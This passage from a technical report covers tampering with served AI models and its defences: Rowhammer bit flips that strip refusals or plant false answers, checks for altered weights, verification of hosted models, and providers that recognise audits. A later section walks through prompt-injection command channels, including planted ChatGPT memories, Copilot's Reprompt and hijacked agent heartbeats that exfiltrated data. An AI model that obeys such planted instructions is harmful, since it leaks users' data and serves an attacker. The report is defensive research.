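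NVIDIA issued new advice on August 21, which OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium, summarised for its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. It also advises operators to monitor memory errors and review who shares each GPU. The attack that used double flips gained control of the host only when the IOMMU was off, but the triple flip worked even with it on.

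ECC is still worth turning on, because an attack then takes days and usually causes errors and resets that an operator can notice. But it's no longer enough to protect a vulnerable card that strangers share, and there is no software patch. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the researchers planned to release their code on November 15.

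GPUThor produced no flips on several other cards, including newer workstation models and the A30, a data-centre card with a different type of memory. GPUHammer had also failed on the A100. These cards may be less vulnerable to Rowhammer, or they may have defences that nobody has yet bypassed.

### Ruining a model and controlling it

An operator would probably notice quickly if a model's accuracy fell to almost zero, and reloading the weights would repair the model. Someone who wants to control a model has to change one behaviour and leave the rest working.

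*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) removed the refusals of five open language models by causing physical bit flips at two memory locations on an A6000 GPU with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off.

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes a more precise attack, in which fewer than 50 bit flips made a language model give a chosen false answer to selected questions. In one example, the model named William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answered unrelated questions correctly. The attack program searches for a flip that makes the false answer more likely without doing much harm on other text, applies it, and repeats. The attack targets weights in a computer's main memory rather than on a GPU, and assumes that the attacker can flip the exact bits the program selects.

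That assumption is hard to meet, because most bits can't be flipped. Even at GPUThor's rate on the A6000, only about one bit in 75,000 flips. But a 16 GB model would still contain about 1.8 million vulnerable bits, compared with 256 at GPUHammer's rate. With more bits to choose from, an attacker could probably find a useful combination more easily, at least with ECC off. No one seems to have tried this with GPUThor. For now, a malicious package is a much easier way to make a precise change, so most operators should deal with that risk first.

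### Isolation, read-only memory and repeated hashing

Rowhammer works against another customer only if both customers' data are in the same memory bank. Some NVIDIA GPUs can divide their memory so that each customer's data stay in separate banks, and in confidential-computing mode each customer gets a whole GPU. Isolating customers in these ways leaves some capacity unused, which matters to cloud companies that rent out shared GPUs by the hour. It also doesn't protect customers from code they run themselves. The Next Web notes that downloaded models, software packages and AI agents may run on the same GPU as the customer's own work.

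Where the hardware and driver support it, an operator can also mark the memory that holds the weights as read-only, so that ordinary writes to it fail. This has almost no effect on speed, but it rules out live weight updates. Malicious code with enough privileges can remove the restriction. Rowhammer bypasses it because the attacker never writes to the protected memory, and GPUThor can change the page tables that enforce it.

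Rehashing the weights periodically can catch changes that get past these barriers. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs say that hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU but only seconds on a GPU, where the data doesn't have to travel to another processor. If one pass took three seconds and the operator ran it every ten minutes, it would use 0.5% of the GPU's time. Hashing each layer separately would spread out the work and show which layer had changed.

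For these checks, the program has to hash the live weights in GPU memory rather than the file. Serving programs often rearrange or compress weights as they load them, so the reference hash should come from a clean copy loaded the same way.

The program that checks the weights should run outside the process that holds them, and at random times. Even then, an attacker might edit the weights just after one check and restore them before the next.

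Cached data is also worth checking. Serving programs save the results of processing text that many requests share, such as a system prompt. A flipped bit in this cache affects every request that reuses it, even though the weights are intact. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each cached block and checking the hash before every reuse. If the hash doesn't match, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the original text.

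### Checking weights as the chip reads them

The gap between checks disappears if the chip verifies the weights every time it reads them. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a system called *SILK* that does this. They assume that the AI chip is trustworthy but that anyone might tamper with the memory outside it.

SILK hides the checks inside the weights. For a model with 4-bit weights, it divides the data into units of 512 weights. The last bit of each weight matters least, so the software that prepares the model flips a few of those 512 bits until they satisfy

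$$Hz = c$$

where $z$ is the list of last bits, $H$ is a secret matrix of zeros and ones, and $c$ is a 36-bit check value. The software computes $c$ with a secret key from the unit's other bits and the units before it. It makes these changes while compressing the model to 4 bits, so that it can adjust later weights to compensate.

The chip computes $c$ again as each unit arrives. Changing one unit also upsets the checks after it, so the chip waits for the next unit to pass before using the first. A tampered unit has about a one in $2^{36}$ chance of getting past that second check. The system locks the key after 64 failures, which limits an attacker's total chance of success to about

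$$\frac{65}{2^{36}}\approx 10^{-9}$$

The chip also holds back its results until it has verified a longer, 128-bit code for each 8 KB segment of weights.

In a simulation of the circuits, SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to read all the weights of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 1.95% for a comparable system that stored its checks separately. With memory four times as fast, SILK added 1.07%. The changes to the weights made the 4-bit models less than 0.4% worse on average on the usual measure of how well they predict text.

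SILK's larger drawback is the extra hardware it needs. The checking circuits and their buffers took up an area equal to a quarter of the accelerator's, and an operator can't add them to GPUs it already owns. Like a signature check, SILK would accept a malicious model that someone had authorised. Qi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the chip.

### Chips with the weights built in

A chip maker can build the weights into the circuit, where neither software nor Rowhammer can change them. The company Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B on its HC1 chip. Fixed weights also save the time and energy that ordinary chips spend moving weights out of memory. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that stores weights in a chip's metal wiring, and puts its throughput at 5,555 times that of an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

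The buyer gives up the ability to update the model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* says the HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, released in mid-2024. Taalas also had to compress the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which reduces the quality of the answers. Repairing a flaw in the weights means replacing the chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) compares its version of the idea to the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s. Having to replace the chip could be an advantage for an operator that wants every update to require someone's physical presence.

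*Exstill* (2026) argues that a chip built for one model becomes obsolete as soon as the model changes. Its design fixes the model's architecture in silicon but loads the weights, so a new version doesn't need a new chip. That makes repairs practical again, but the weights once more need protection from tampering.

The HC1 isn't completely fixed either, because it accepts adapters, which the operator still has to check. A rank-16 adapter covering every main matrix in Llama 3.1 8B holds about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at 2 bytes each. A processor that hashes 2 GB per second could check it in about 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough to repeat before every conversation.

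## Checking a remotely served model from its outputs

Customers who use a model over the internet usually see only the text it returns and can't inspect the server. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money at their expense, such as answering with a smaller model, skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a long conversation or returning a cached answer. The provider could also store the model's numbers in fewer bits (quantisation). A 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit original, and its answers are often only slightly worse.

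### Why an honest server gives different answers

Running the same prompt on a trusted copy and comparing the answers is the obvious check, but identical models can give different answers because servers normally pick each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, though rounding in the computation can still change the answer.

Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference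 can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. Special software can keep the additions in a fixed order, which makes runs identical on the same hardware. But a customer rarely has the provider's exact chips and software, so the check has to tolerate some rounding differences.

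### Replaying an answer with the same random seed

Random sampling is easier to deal with than rounding. A server's "random" numbers come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. Many servers use these numbers to add noise $g_i$ to each token's score $z_i$, and then pick the token with the highest total:

$$s_i = z_i + T g_i$$

This gives each token the probability it should have at temperature $T$. A verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise exactly, so only rounding should cause disagreements.

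Karvonen and colleagues built Token-DiFR on this fact. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position in a single pass. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer. The verifier adds the noise and measures how far the provider's token $t$ falls below the top token:

$$\delta = \max_i s_i - s_t$$

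Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.30 for "cat", 5.25 for "dog" and 1.50 for "fish". If the provider answered "cat", $\delta$ is 0. If it answered "dog", $\delta$ is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it answered "fish", $\delta$ is 3.80, which is very hard to explain by rounding. Each position is scored using the provider's own earlier text, so one mismatched token doesn't invalidate the comparison at later positions.

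More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. A 4-bit model also produces mostly the same tokens, so the verifier has to average $\delta$ over many of them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 300-token batch from the 4-bit version had a higher average than an honest batch 99.9% of the time. Storing the model's cached data in 8 bits was a subtler change, and it took about 3,000 tokens to reach 99.8%. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was still hard to detect after 10,000 tokens when the honest batches came from a mixture of machines, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's.

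Without the seed, a verifier can measure the probability the trusted model assigns to the provider's tokens. Detecting quantisation this way takes roughly five to ten times as many samples as with the seed, and a provider can evade the check by adjusting the temperature. In one test, a 4-bit model running at a slightly lower temperature produced text with the expected average probability, so this simpler check did little better than chance, although Token-DiFR still detected the model.

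At temperature zero there is no noise to recreate, so customers can already use the method on open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. The test found a real change in the model package, but the score alone didn't show which part had changed.

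### Compact records of internal values

A verifier can learn little about a model's computation from its output tokens, but much more from its internal values, or activations, because quantising the model shifts them even when the chosen token stays the same. Sending all the activations would take far too much data, so the provider can send a short record of them for the verifier to compare with one it computes itself.

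*TOPLOC* records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between activation vectors. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR distinguished 4-bit computation from correct computation using two tokens, and detected the 8-bit cache using about 16.

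*TOPLOC* reports 100% accuracy at detecting changes of model, prompt and precision, but a later paper, *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), found that it caught only 62% of 4-bit substitutions. The weakness seems to be TOPLOC's fixed threshold rather than its records, because a classifier that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the same kind of record detected 4-bit models within a few tokens.

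These records have a more basic limit, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A provider could write an answer by any means, run the correct model over the finished text and send the resulting activations. The record would pass even though the correct model didn't generate the answer. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves the provider no compute, because it still has to run the correct model. But running a model over finished text takes several times less compute than generating the text. If that step takes a quarter of the compute and writing the answer with a small model takes a tenth, the provider still uses about 65% less. Combining the records with Token-DiFR removes this limit, as long as the verifier has the seed.

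### Committing to the computation before the check

Replay requires a GPU large enough to run the model. Baser and colleagues avoid this requirement by having the provider commit to its intermediate results and then checking only a few of them.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a larger set of data without revealing it. TensorCommitments treats the activations as values of a polynomial $f$. If $f$ really has the value $y$ at the point $\omega$, then $f(X)-y$ divides exactly by $X-\omega$. For example, let $f(X)=X^2+1$, so that $f(2)=5$:

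$$f(X)-5 = X^2-4 = (X-2)(X+2)$$

A provider that falsely claimed $f(2)=6$ would have to divide $X^2-5$ by $X-2$, which leaves a remainder of −1. The system tests the division at a point that nobody should know, using encrypted values from a one-time setup. Anyone who kept a record of that point could forge proofs. The real system uses polynomials in several variables because they are much faster to build for data with the shape of a model's activations.

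After the provider has committed, the verifier picks some layers, asks for a few of their values and recomputes them from the weights. If it picks an altered layer with probability $p$, and a fraction $\rho$ of that layer's values are wrong by more than the tolerance, then checking $k$ values catches the change with probability

$$p\left[1-(1-\rho)^k\right]$$

With $p=0.2$, $\rho=0.1$ and $k=30$, one audit has about a 19% chance of success. The chance of escaping 20 independent audits is about 1.4%.

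On LLaMA2-13B, the method added 99 milliseconds to an answer that took 10.2 seconds, and the verifier needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. The method caught 90% of 4-bit substitutions. Baser and colleagues say it doesn't prove the whole inference correct, since a change can fall within the tolerance or in a layer the verifier never picks. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a related layer-by-layer system, also considers a provider that knows in advance which layers will be checked and tampers only with the others. The verifier should therefore choose layers at random, after the commitment.

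### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company that keeps its weights secret can't let customers replay its model. It can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from those weights without revealing them.

Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. To check a claimed matrix product $C=AB$, a verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

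$$Cr = A(Br)$$

For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic uses about two billion possible numbers, a wrong $C$ has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems extend this idea to steps other than matrix multiplication, and they don't require the verifier to see the matrices.

Producing the proof still takes much longer than the computation itself, 41 to 50 times as long in the tests in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Proving a 4,096-token run of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Sable does not hide the weights, and a customer could reconstruct them from about 19,000 proofs, so it suits only open-weight models.

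Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and an answer that the provider cut short still passes. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the same text.

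Both systems also require the provider to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the results of ordinary rounding aren't reproducible enough to prove. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so an operator would have to test and approve that version as a new model.

Song's proposal checks random pieces of the ordinary computation instead. At its default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, so a proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. The largest full demonstrations so far used small models, so the method isn't ready for the biggest commercial ones.

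A customer can check a provider by asking for proofs of a random sample of answers. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for 10% of requests, and the customer later asks for proofs of 30 past answers chosen at random. The chance that at least one comes from the other model is $1-0.9^{30}$, or 96%. At Sable's price, the proofs would cost less than two dollars. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers the customer will pick.

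### Statistical tests on text alone

If the provider offers no seed, record or proof, the customer can still collect answers and compare them with answers from a trusted source. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, calls model equality testing the only defence of this kind among those it covers that a customer can run alone. The test compares how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets:

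$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted model, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the provider, and $k$ measures similarity. For one-word answers, $k$ can be 1 if two words match and 0 otherwise. If the trusted model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the provider's model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, the result is $0.68+0.52-1.12=0.08$. Identical models would give zero, apart from random variation in the sampled answers.

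With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes. Small changes are harder to detect, and detection also depends on the model's size. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier distinguished 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing with the 8-billion-parameter model.

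For a closed model, the only reference may be the vendor's own earlier answers. The customer can save a set of answers when it approves the model and repeat the same questions later, which detects silent changes but can't confirm which model was there at the start. One-word answers keep this cheap. If an answer's frequency changes from $p$ to $q$, the number of samples needed from each date is about

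$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p(1-p)+q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}$$

for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. A fall from 50% to 40% takes about 385 answers from each date. A customer who buys the model through a reseller can use the vendor's own service as the reference, as in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), where an audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens.

The table compares what each method takes to detect 4-bit weights. The tests used different models, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

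| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | Detection of 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, a GPU and the seed (no seed at temperature zero) | Nothing extra for the provider; one pass over the text for the verifier | About 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, a GPU and records from the provider | A short record; one pass over the text | 2 tokens |
| *TOPLOC* | Weights, a GPU and records from the provider | 8 bytes per token; one pass over the text | 62% of cases with its fixed threshold; a few tokens with a trained classifier |
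| TensorCommitments | Weights of the checked layers and a trusted setup, but no GPU | About 1% more time for the provider | 90% of cases; no token count given |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the approved model | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computation | No valid proof for any token that needs the approved weights |
| Model equality testing | Trusted samples of the same model's answers | About ten answers per prompt | 77.4% median detection across several kinds of change; no separate token count |

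### Working through an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a provider is secretly running a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. The provider shares its seeds, so the auditor uses Token-DiFR. In Karvonen and colleagues' measurements, tokens from an honest provider had an average $\delta$ of less than 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Tokens from the 4-bit version had an average of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

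The auditor accepts a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, so a daily audit would wrongly accuse an honest provider about once in three years. On a bell curve, that rate lies 3.09 standard deviations above the average. With 1,000 tokens, the threshold is

$$0.005 + 3.09\times\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.0089$$

The 4-bit model's average over 1,000 tokens would be around 0.04, with a standard deviation of $0.21/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.0066. That average would be about 4.7 standard deviations above the threshold, so it would fall below the threshold less than once in 500,000 audits.

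Real scores don't follow a bell curve closely, because most are zero and a few are large. The auditor should use the calculation to choose a sample size, then draw many 1,000-token batches from trusted machines and set the threshold at the value that only one batch in 1,000 exceeds.

If the average is 0.004, the provider passes, and the auditor can be confident that the provider wasn't using the 4-bit model for all the tested requests. A pass is also evidence that the provider used the expected chat template and system prompt, since a different context would have changed the scores.

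Smaller changes could still go undetected. By the same calculation, a model with an 8-bit cache would pass about a third of the time, and the auditor would need around 10,000 tokens to catch it reliably. A provider that sent only 10% of requests to the 4-bit model would have an average of about 0.0085 and would pass more than half the time. The auditor needs more tokens to catch that and should spread them over many separate requests.

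### Changes that appear only on rare inputs

An average can miss rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the software pick one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average $\delta$ didn't distinguish the faulty version from honest machines. Using only the largest 0.01% of scores, they could detect the bug from 10,000 tokens.

A planted trigger is harder to find. If it isn't among the test prompts, sampling more tokens from those prompts won't reveal it. Real traffic may contain the trigger, so checking it gives the auditor a better chance. An agent's operator could replay an answer before allowing any action that would be hard to undo.

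Like a signature check, replay and zero-knowledge proofs can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved weights.

### Providers that recognise the test

A provider can serve the correct model to anyone who seems to be testing it. Checks at temperature zero are easy to spot because ordinary users rarely choose that setting, and published test questions are even easier to spot. *One Token Is Enough* considers providers that send known test prompts to the real model and others that try to imitate its answers.

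Keeping test questions secret helps for a while. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted auditor prepares secret test material and later judges the provider from its public responses. But a provider can still look for unusual accounts or patterns of use that might reveal a test.

Choosing the sample after the provider has answered is safer, because the provider can't go back and use a better model for those requests. The customer saves its ordinary prompts, answers and seeds, and picks some at random for replay. The customer should choose the seeds itself, because a provider that chose them could try several and keep the answer it preferred. For sensitive conversations, the customer also has to trust the auditor with the text.

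### Undisclosed steering

Camargo describes Probability Placement, a commercial use of steering rules in serving code. A general assistant would recommend a sponsor's product a little more often, without labelling the recommendation as an advertisement. Camargo presents this as technically possible, not as a known practice.

If an assistant normally recommends a certain brand 20% of the time, adding 0.69 to the score of the brand's name doubles its odds and raises the share to 33%. The name might come up once in 1,000 tokens. Even if steering changed that choice, $\delta$ would be at most 0.69, which adds less than 0.0007 to the average, so the audit above would almost certainly miss the steering.

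A targeted test works much better. By the formula for one-word answers, an auditor would need about 170 recommendations from the service and 170 from a trusted copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. But the auditor has to guess the right topic, and if the steering depends on who the user is, an auditor's account may never receive it. If a closed model steered its answers from the beginning, the customer has no unsteered answers to compare them with.

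Even if a test finds a difference, Camargo's proof means that an auditor can't tell from the outputs alone whether the weights or a steering rule caused it. To find out, the auditor needs access to the serving code and its settings, or hardware attestation that covers them.

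## How fetched web content becomes a channel for new instructions

The checks described so far look for altered weights, files or software. An attacker who puts instructions on a web page alters none of these. The model fetches the page, reads it into its context and may follow the instructions. This may produce only one wrong answer, but it can give the attacker lasting control if the model keeps reading the attacker's instructions in later sessions.

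### A single injection, a lasting injection and a channel

Suppose a travel assistant reads a web page containing a single prompt injection, a hidden instruction to recommend a particular hotel. If the assistant complies, one user gets a bad recommendation, and the next conversation starts without the instruction.

The effect lasts longer if the text also gets the assistant to save a note about the hotel in its memory, because every later conversation then includes the note. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a researcher planted a false memory in ChatGPT, and the macOS app then sent his server a copy of everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to view a link with a malicious image. In January 2026 the security company Radware also planted lasting instructions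 in ChatGPT's memory, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*.

A planted note like this is fixed, so the attacker would need a second injection to promote a different hotel. But if the note directs the assistant to read a certain web page before each conversation and follow the instructions there, the page becomes a hidden instruction channel. The attacker can then edit the page to promote a hotel on Monday and request the user's files on Tuesday, without another injection.

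In the notation used earlier, let $m$ be the planted note, $x_t$ the contents of the attacker's page at time $t$, and $u_t$ the rest of the context. The output is

$$y_t \sim P(y \mid m,\ x_t,\ u_t;\ \theta)$$

The weights $\theta$ and the note $m$ stay the same, but the attacker can choose a new $x_t$ for every reading.

According to Brodt and colleagues, this kind of remote control requires that the attacker have a lasting foothold in the application and that the application fetch untrusted content from the internet. If the application fetches no outside content, a model with a poisoned memory keeps following its old instructions. A model that browses but keeps nothing between sessions will return to the attacker's page only by chance.

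Planted instructions take effect more reliably in some places than in others. ChatGPT loads its saved memories into every conversation, so a false memory always takes effect. A poisoned email or document takes effect only when the application retrieves it. If the application does so in 5% of sessions, the chance of at least one retrieval in 20 sessions is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The attacker may not need to plant a foothold if an operator already schedules an agent to read the same public discussion page every morning, because anyone who can post there can try new instructions daily. Some software projects deliberately create a similar channel by using hidden text to coordinate their own agents, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of such text on the code-sharing site GitHub. An outsider who managed to edit or imitate that text might be able to direct those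 agents too.

### Why checks on the weights find nothing

The hash of the weights matches the approved value before and after the attack, whether the operator hashes the files or the copy in memory. A startup attestation report also stays correct, because the server loaded the approved model and software.

Replaying the answer on a trusted copy doesn't detect instructions hidden in a fetched page either. The auditor has to give the copy the same context, including the page, and the copy then favours the same tokens. The provider rightly passes the check, because the approved model did write the answer. Leaving the page out would produce a mismatch, but the same would happen with any honest answer based on a web page.

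Dherin and colleagues showed that a text affects a transformer block as a small change to its weights would. Whoever controls a web page that the model fetches can change the text before each reading, and so change its implicit effect on the weights. This channel can therefore be nearly as useful to an attacker as the ability to update the model.

Someone who inspects the planted note may find only a web address and an instruction to read the page. The harmful instruction might not exist yet, or the attacker might have already replaced it with something harmless. Reinstalling the model would not remove the note.

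### The ChatGPT demonstration of October 2024

*AI Domination*, from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the first attack that Brodt and colleagues count as remote control through prompts alone. Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI in early October 2024.

The attack began when a user asked ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue, a public page where people normally report software bugs. Text on the page got ChatGPT to save a memory that directed it to fetch more instructions from other GitHub issues. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to check for them once a day, but for the demonstration it checked whenever the user started a conversation or said hello.

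ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had read, so reopening the same address would have returned old instructions. Rehberger therefore numbered the issues and had ChatGPT keep a counter in its memory, so it would open a new page each time.

OpenAI also limited which sites ChatGPT could open, but it approved them by name, and the approved list included GitHub, where almost anyone can write a page.

The first instruction changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Later ones added more false memories, and one had ChatGPT draw a picture based on everything it remembered. The picture showed a 102-year-old named Neo living in the Matrix.

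Stealing data took an extra step because an attacker can't see GitHub's server logs. Rehberger needed another approved site that would record ChatGPT's requests and show them to him, and found one in a cloud storage service. He recommended that OpenAI ask users before saving memories, fix the gaps in the approved list and stop automatic tool use once untrusted text is in the context.

### Reprompt, January 2026

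The next case involved Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, the victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. The prompt sent Copilot to a server run by the researchers, and each reply from the server contained the next request.

In the demonstration, the server asked for the time, then the user's location, then other information Copilot had about the user, and finally a summary of the last conversation. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from web requests, but it applied only to the first request. The exchange continued even after the user closed the tab.

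The server could choose each question after seeing the previous answer. If an answer revealed the user's industry, for example, the server could ask about that industry next. A security tool that inspected only the original link couldn't have determined what data would leave.

Reprompt only weakly meets the condition of a lasting foothold. Brodt and colleagues classify it as persisting only for the session, so the attacker would presumably need another click to regain control later. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. But in June 2026, Varonis reported a similar attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search.

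### Agent Commander, March 2026

Chatbots respond when a user prompts them, but many newer agents run all day and start tasks on their own. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes a server built to control such agents remotely. Rehberger used an email to take over OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and a document to take over a related agent, Kimi Claw. A third agent, NanoClaw, was taken over just by visiting a website.

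By default, OpenClaw reads a file of routine tasks every 30 minutes, a check its developers call a heartbeat. The injected instructions added to this file a task to contact Agent Commander and ask for work. NanoClaw had no heartbeat, so the attack created a scheduled task instead.

Rehberger could then type tasks in ordinary English. One was to open the user's Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it. The agent worked out the steps itself, and Rehberger didn't have to install any conventional malware.

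The heartbeat also helped because an agent can finish one without messaging the user, and because users often run it on a weaker model to save money. Embrace The Red recommends running heartbeats less often instead of switching to a cheaper model.

Control was unreliable. One OpenClaw agent noticed the planted task, but only later, while summarising the day's notes for its memory. Another eventually ignored its heartbeat instructions altogether, and some agents carried out only part of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching the attacks, but after some testing Rehberger found reliable ways to get them past it. The post shows that the method can work but gives no overall success rate.

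### How quickly new instructions arrive

An agent that checks every 30 minutes reads its instructions 48 times a day. If the attacker posts new instructions at a random moment, the agent reads them 15 minutes later on average and at most 30 minutes later.

Partial obedience makes the delay longer. Suppose the agent checks every $T$ minutes and follows a new instruction with probability $q$ each time it reads it. It ignores the instruction $(1-q)/q$ times on average before following it, so the average delay is

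$$D = \frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-q}{q} = T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

An agent that checks every 30 minutes and obeys half the time takes 45 minutes on average to obey. If it obeys only one time in ten, the average rises to 4 hours and 45 minutes.

More frequent checks also give the agent more chances to notice something wrong. The last column of this table is calculated with an independent 1% chance of noticing at each reading.

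| Time between checks | Readings a day | Average delay if the agent always obeys | Average delay if it obeys half the time | Chance it notices nothing in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 3% |
| 6 hours | 4 | 3 hours | 9 hours | 75% |
| 24 hours | 1 | 12 hours | 36 hours | 93% |

A patient attacker would therefore choose infrequent checks, and Rehberger expects future compromised agents to work this way. But the readings may not be independent. He suggests that an agent that repeatedly follows a planted task may come to treat it as something the user wants, which would make frequent checks less risky for the attacker than the table implies.

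### How many known attacks reached remote control

Brodt and colleagues use the term "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. They divide such attacks into a seven-stage "kill chain", though an attack can skip stages. They apply this framework to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
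| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its refusals or the application's rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for files, tools and accounts that the attack could use | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive for later reading | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
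| Action on objective | The model does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data | 36 |

Three cases covered two stages, 11 covered three, 13 covered four, nine covered five, and none covered six or seven. The attacks have become more elaborate over time. At least four stages were covered by none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

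The two cases of command and control are the ChatGPT demonstration and Reprompt. Agent Commander appeared too late to be counted. These numbers don't show how common such attacks are, because the researchers chose prominent cases and many of those were demonstrations.

The number is low partly because some attackers have an easier option. If an agent can run code, an injection can make it install ordinary remote-control software, as happened in demonstrations against Claude's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin. The attacker then controls the machine directly and no longer needs the model. A prompt-based channel is more useful when an assistant can browse and store memories but can't run programs, or when security software would detect conventional malware.

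The first real financial loss that Brodt and colleagues record came in November 2024, when someone got an AI agent called Freysa to release $47,000 in cryptocurrency by messaging it directly, again without using a web page.

### What researchers have found on live websites

Several groups have searched the web to see what injections people are actually trying. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed about 15,300 injections among 1.2 billion web addresses, roughly one in 78,000. At that rate, an agent that read 100 random pages a day would have about a 37% chance of encountering at least one injection in a year.

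Most of the instructions a model met in web pages would probably be harmless. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Google looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match and then checked the results by hand. Many matches were articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its article on the subject by asking AI agents not to follow the examples.

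Among the real injections, Google found many pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to promote their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. One page was designed to lure agents to another page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

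The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That may be an early sign of something more serious, but Google doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentage. The archive also leaves out most social media.

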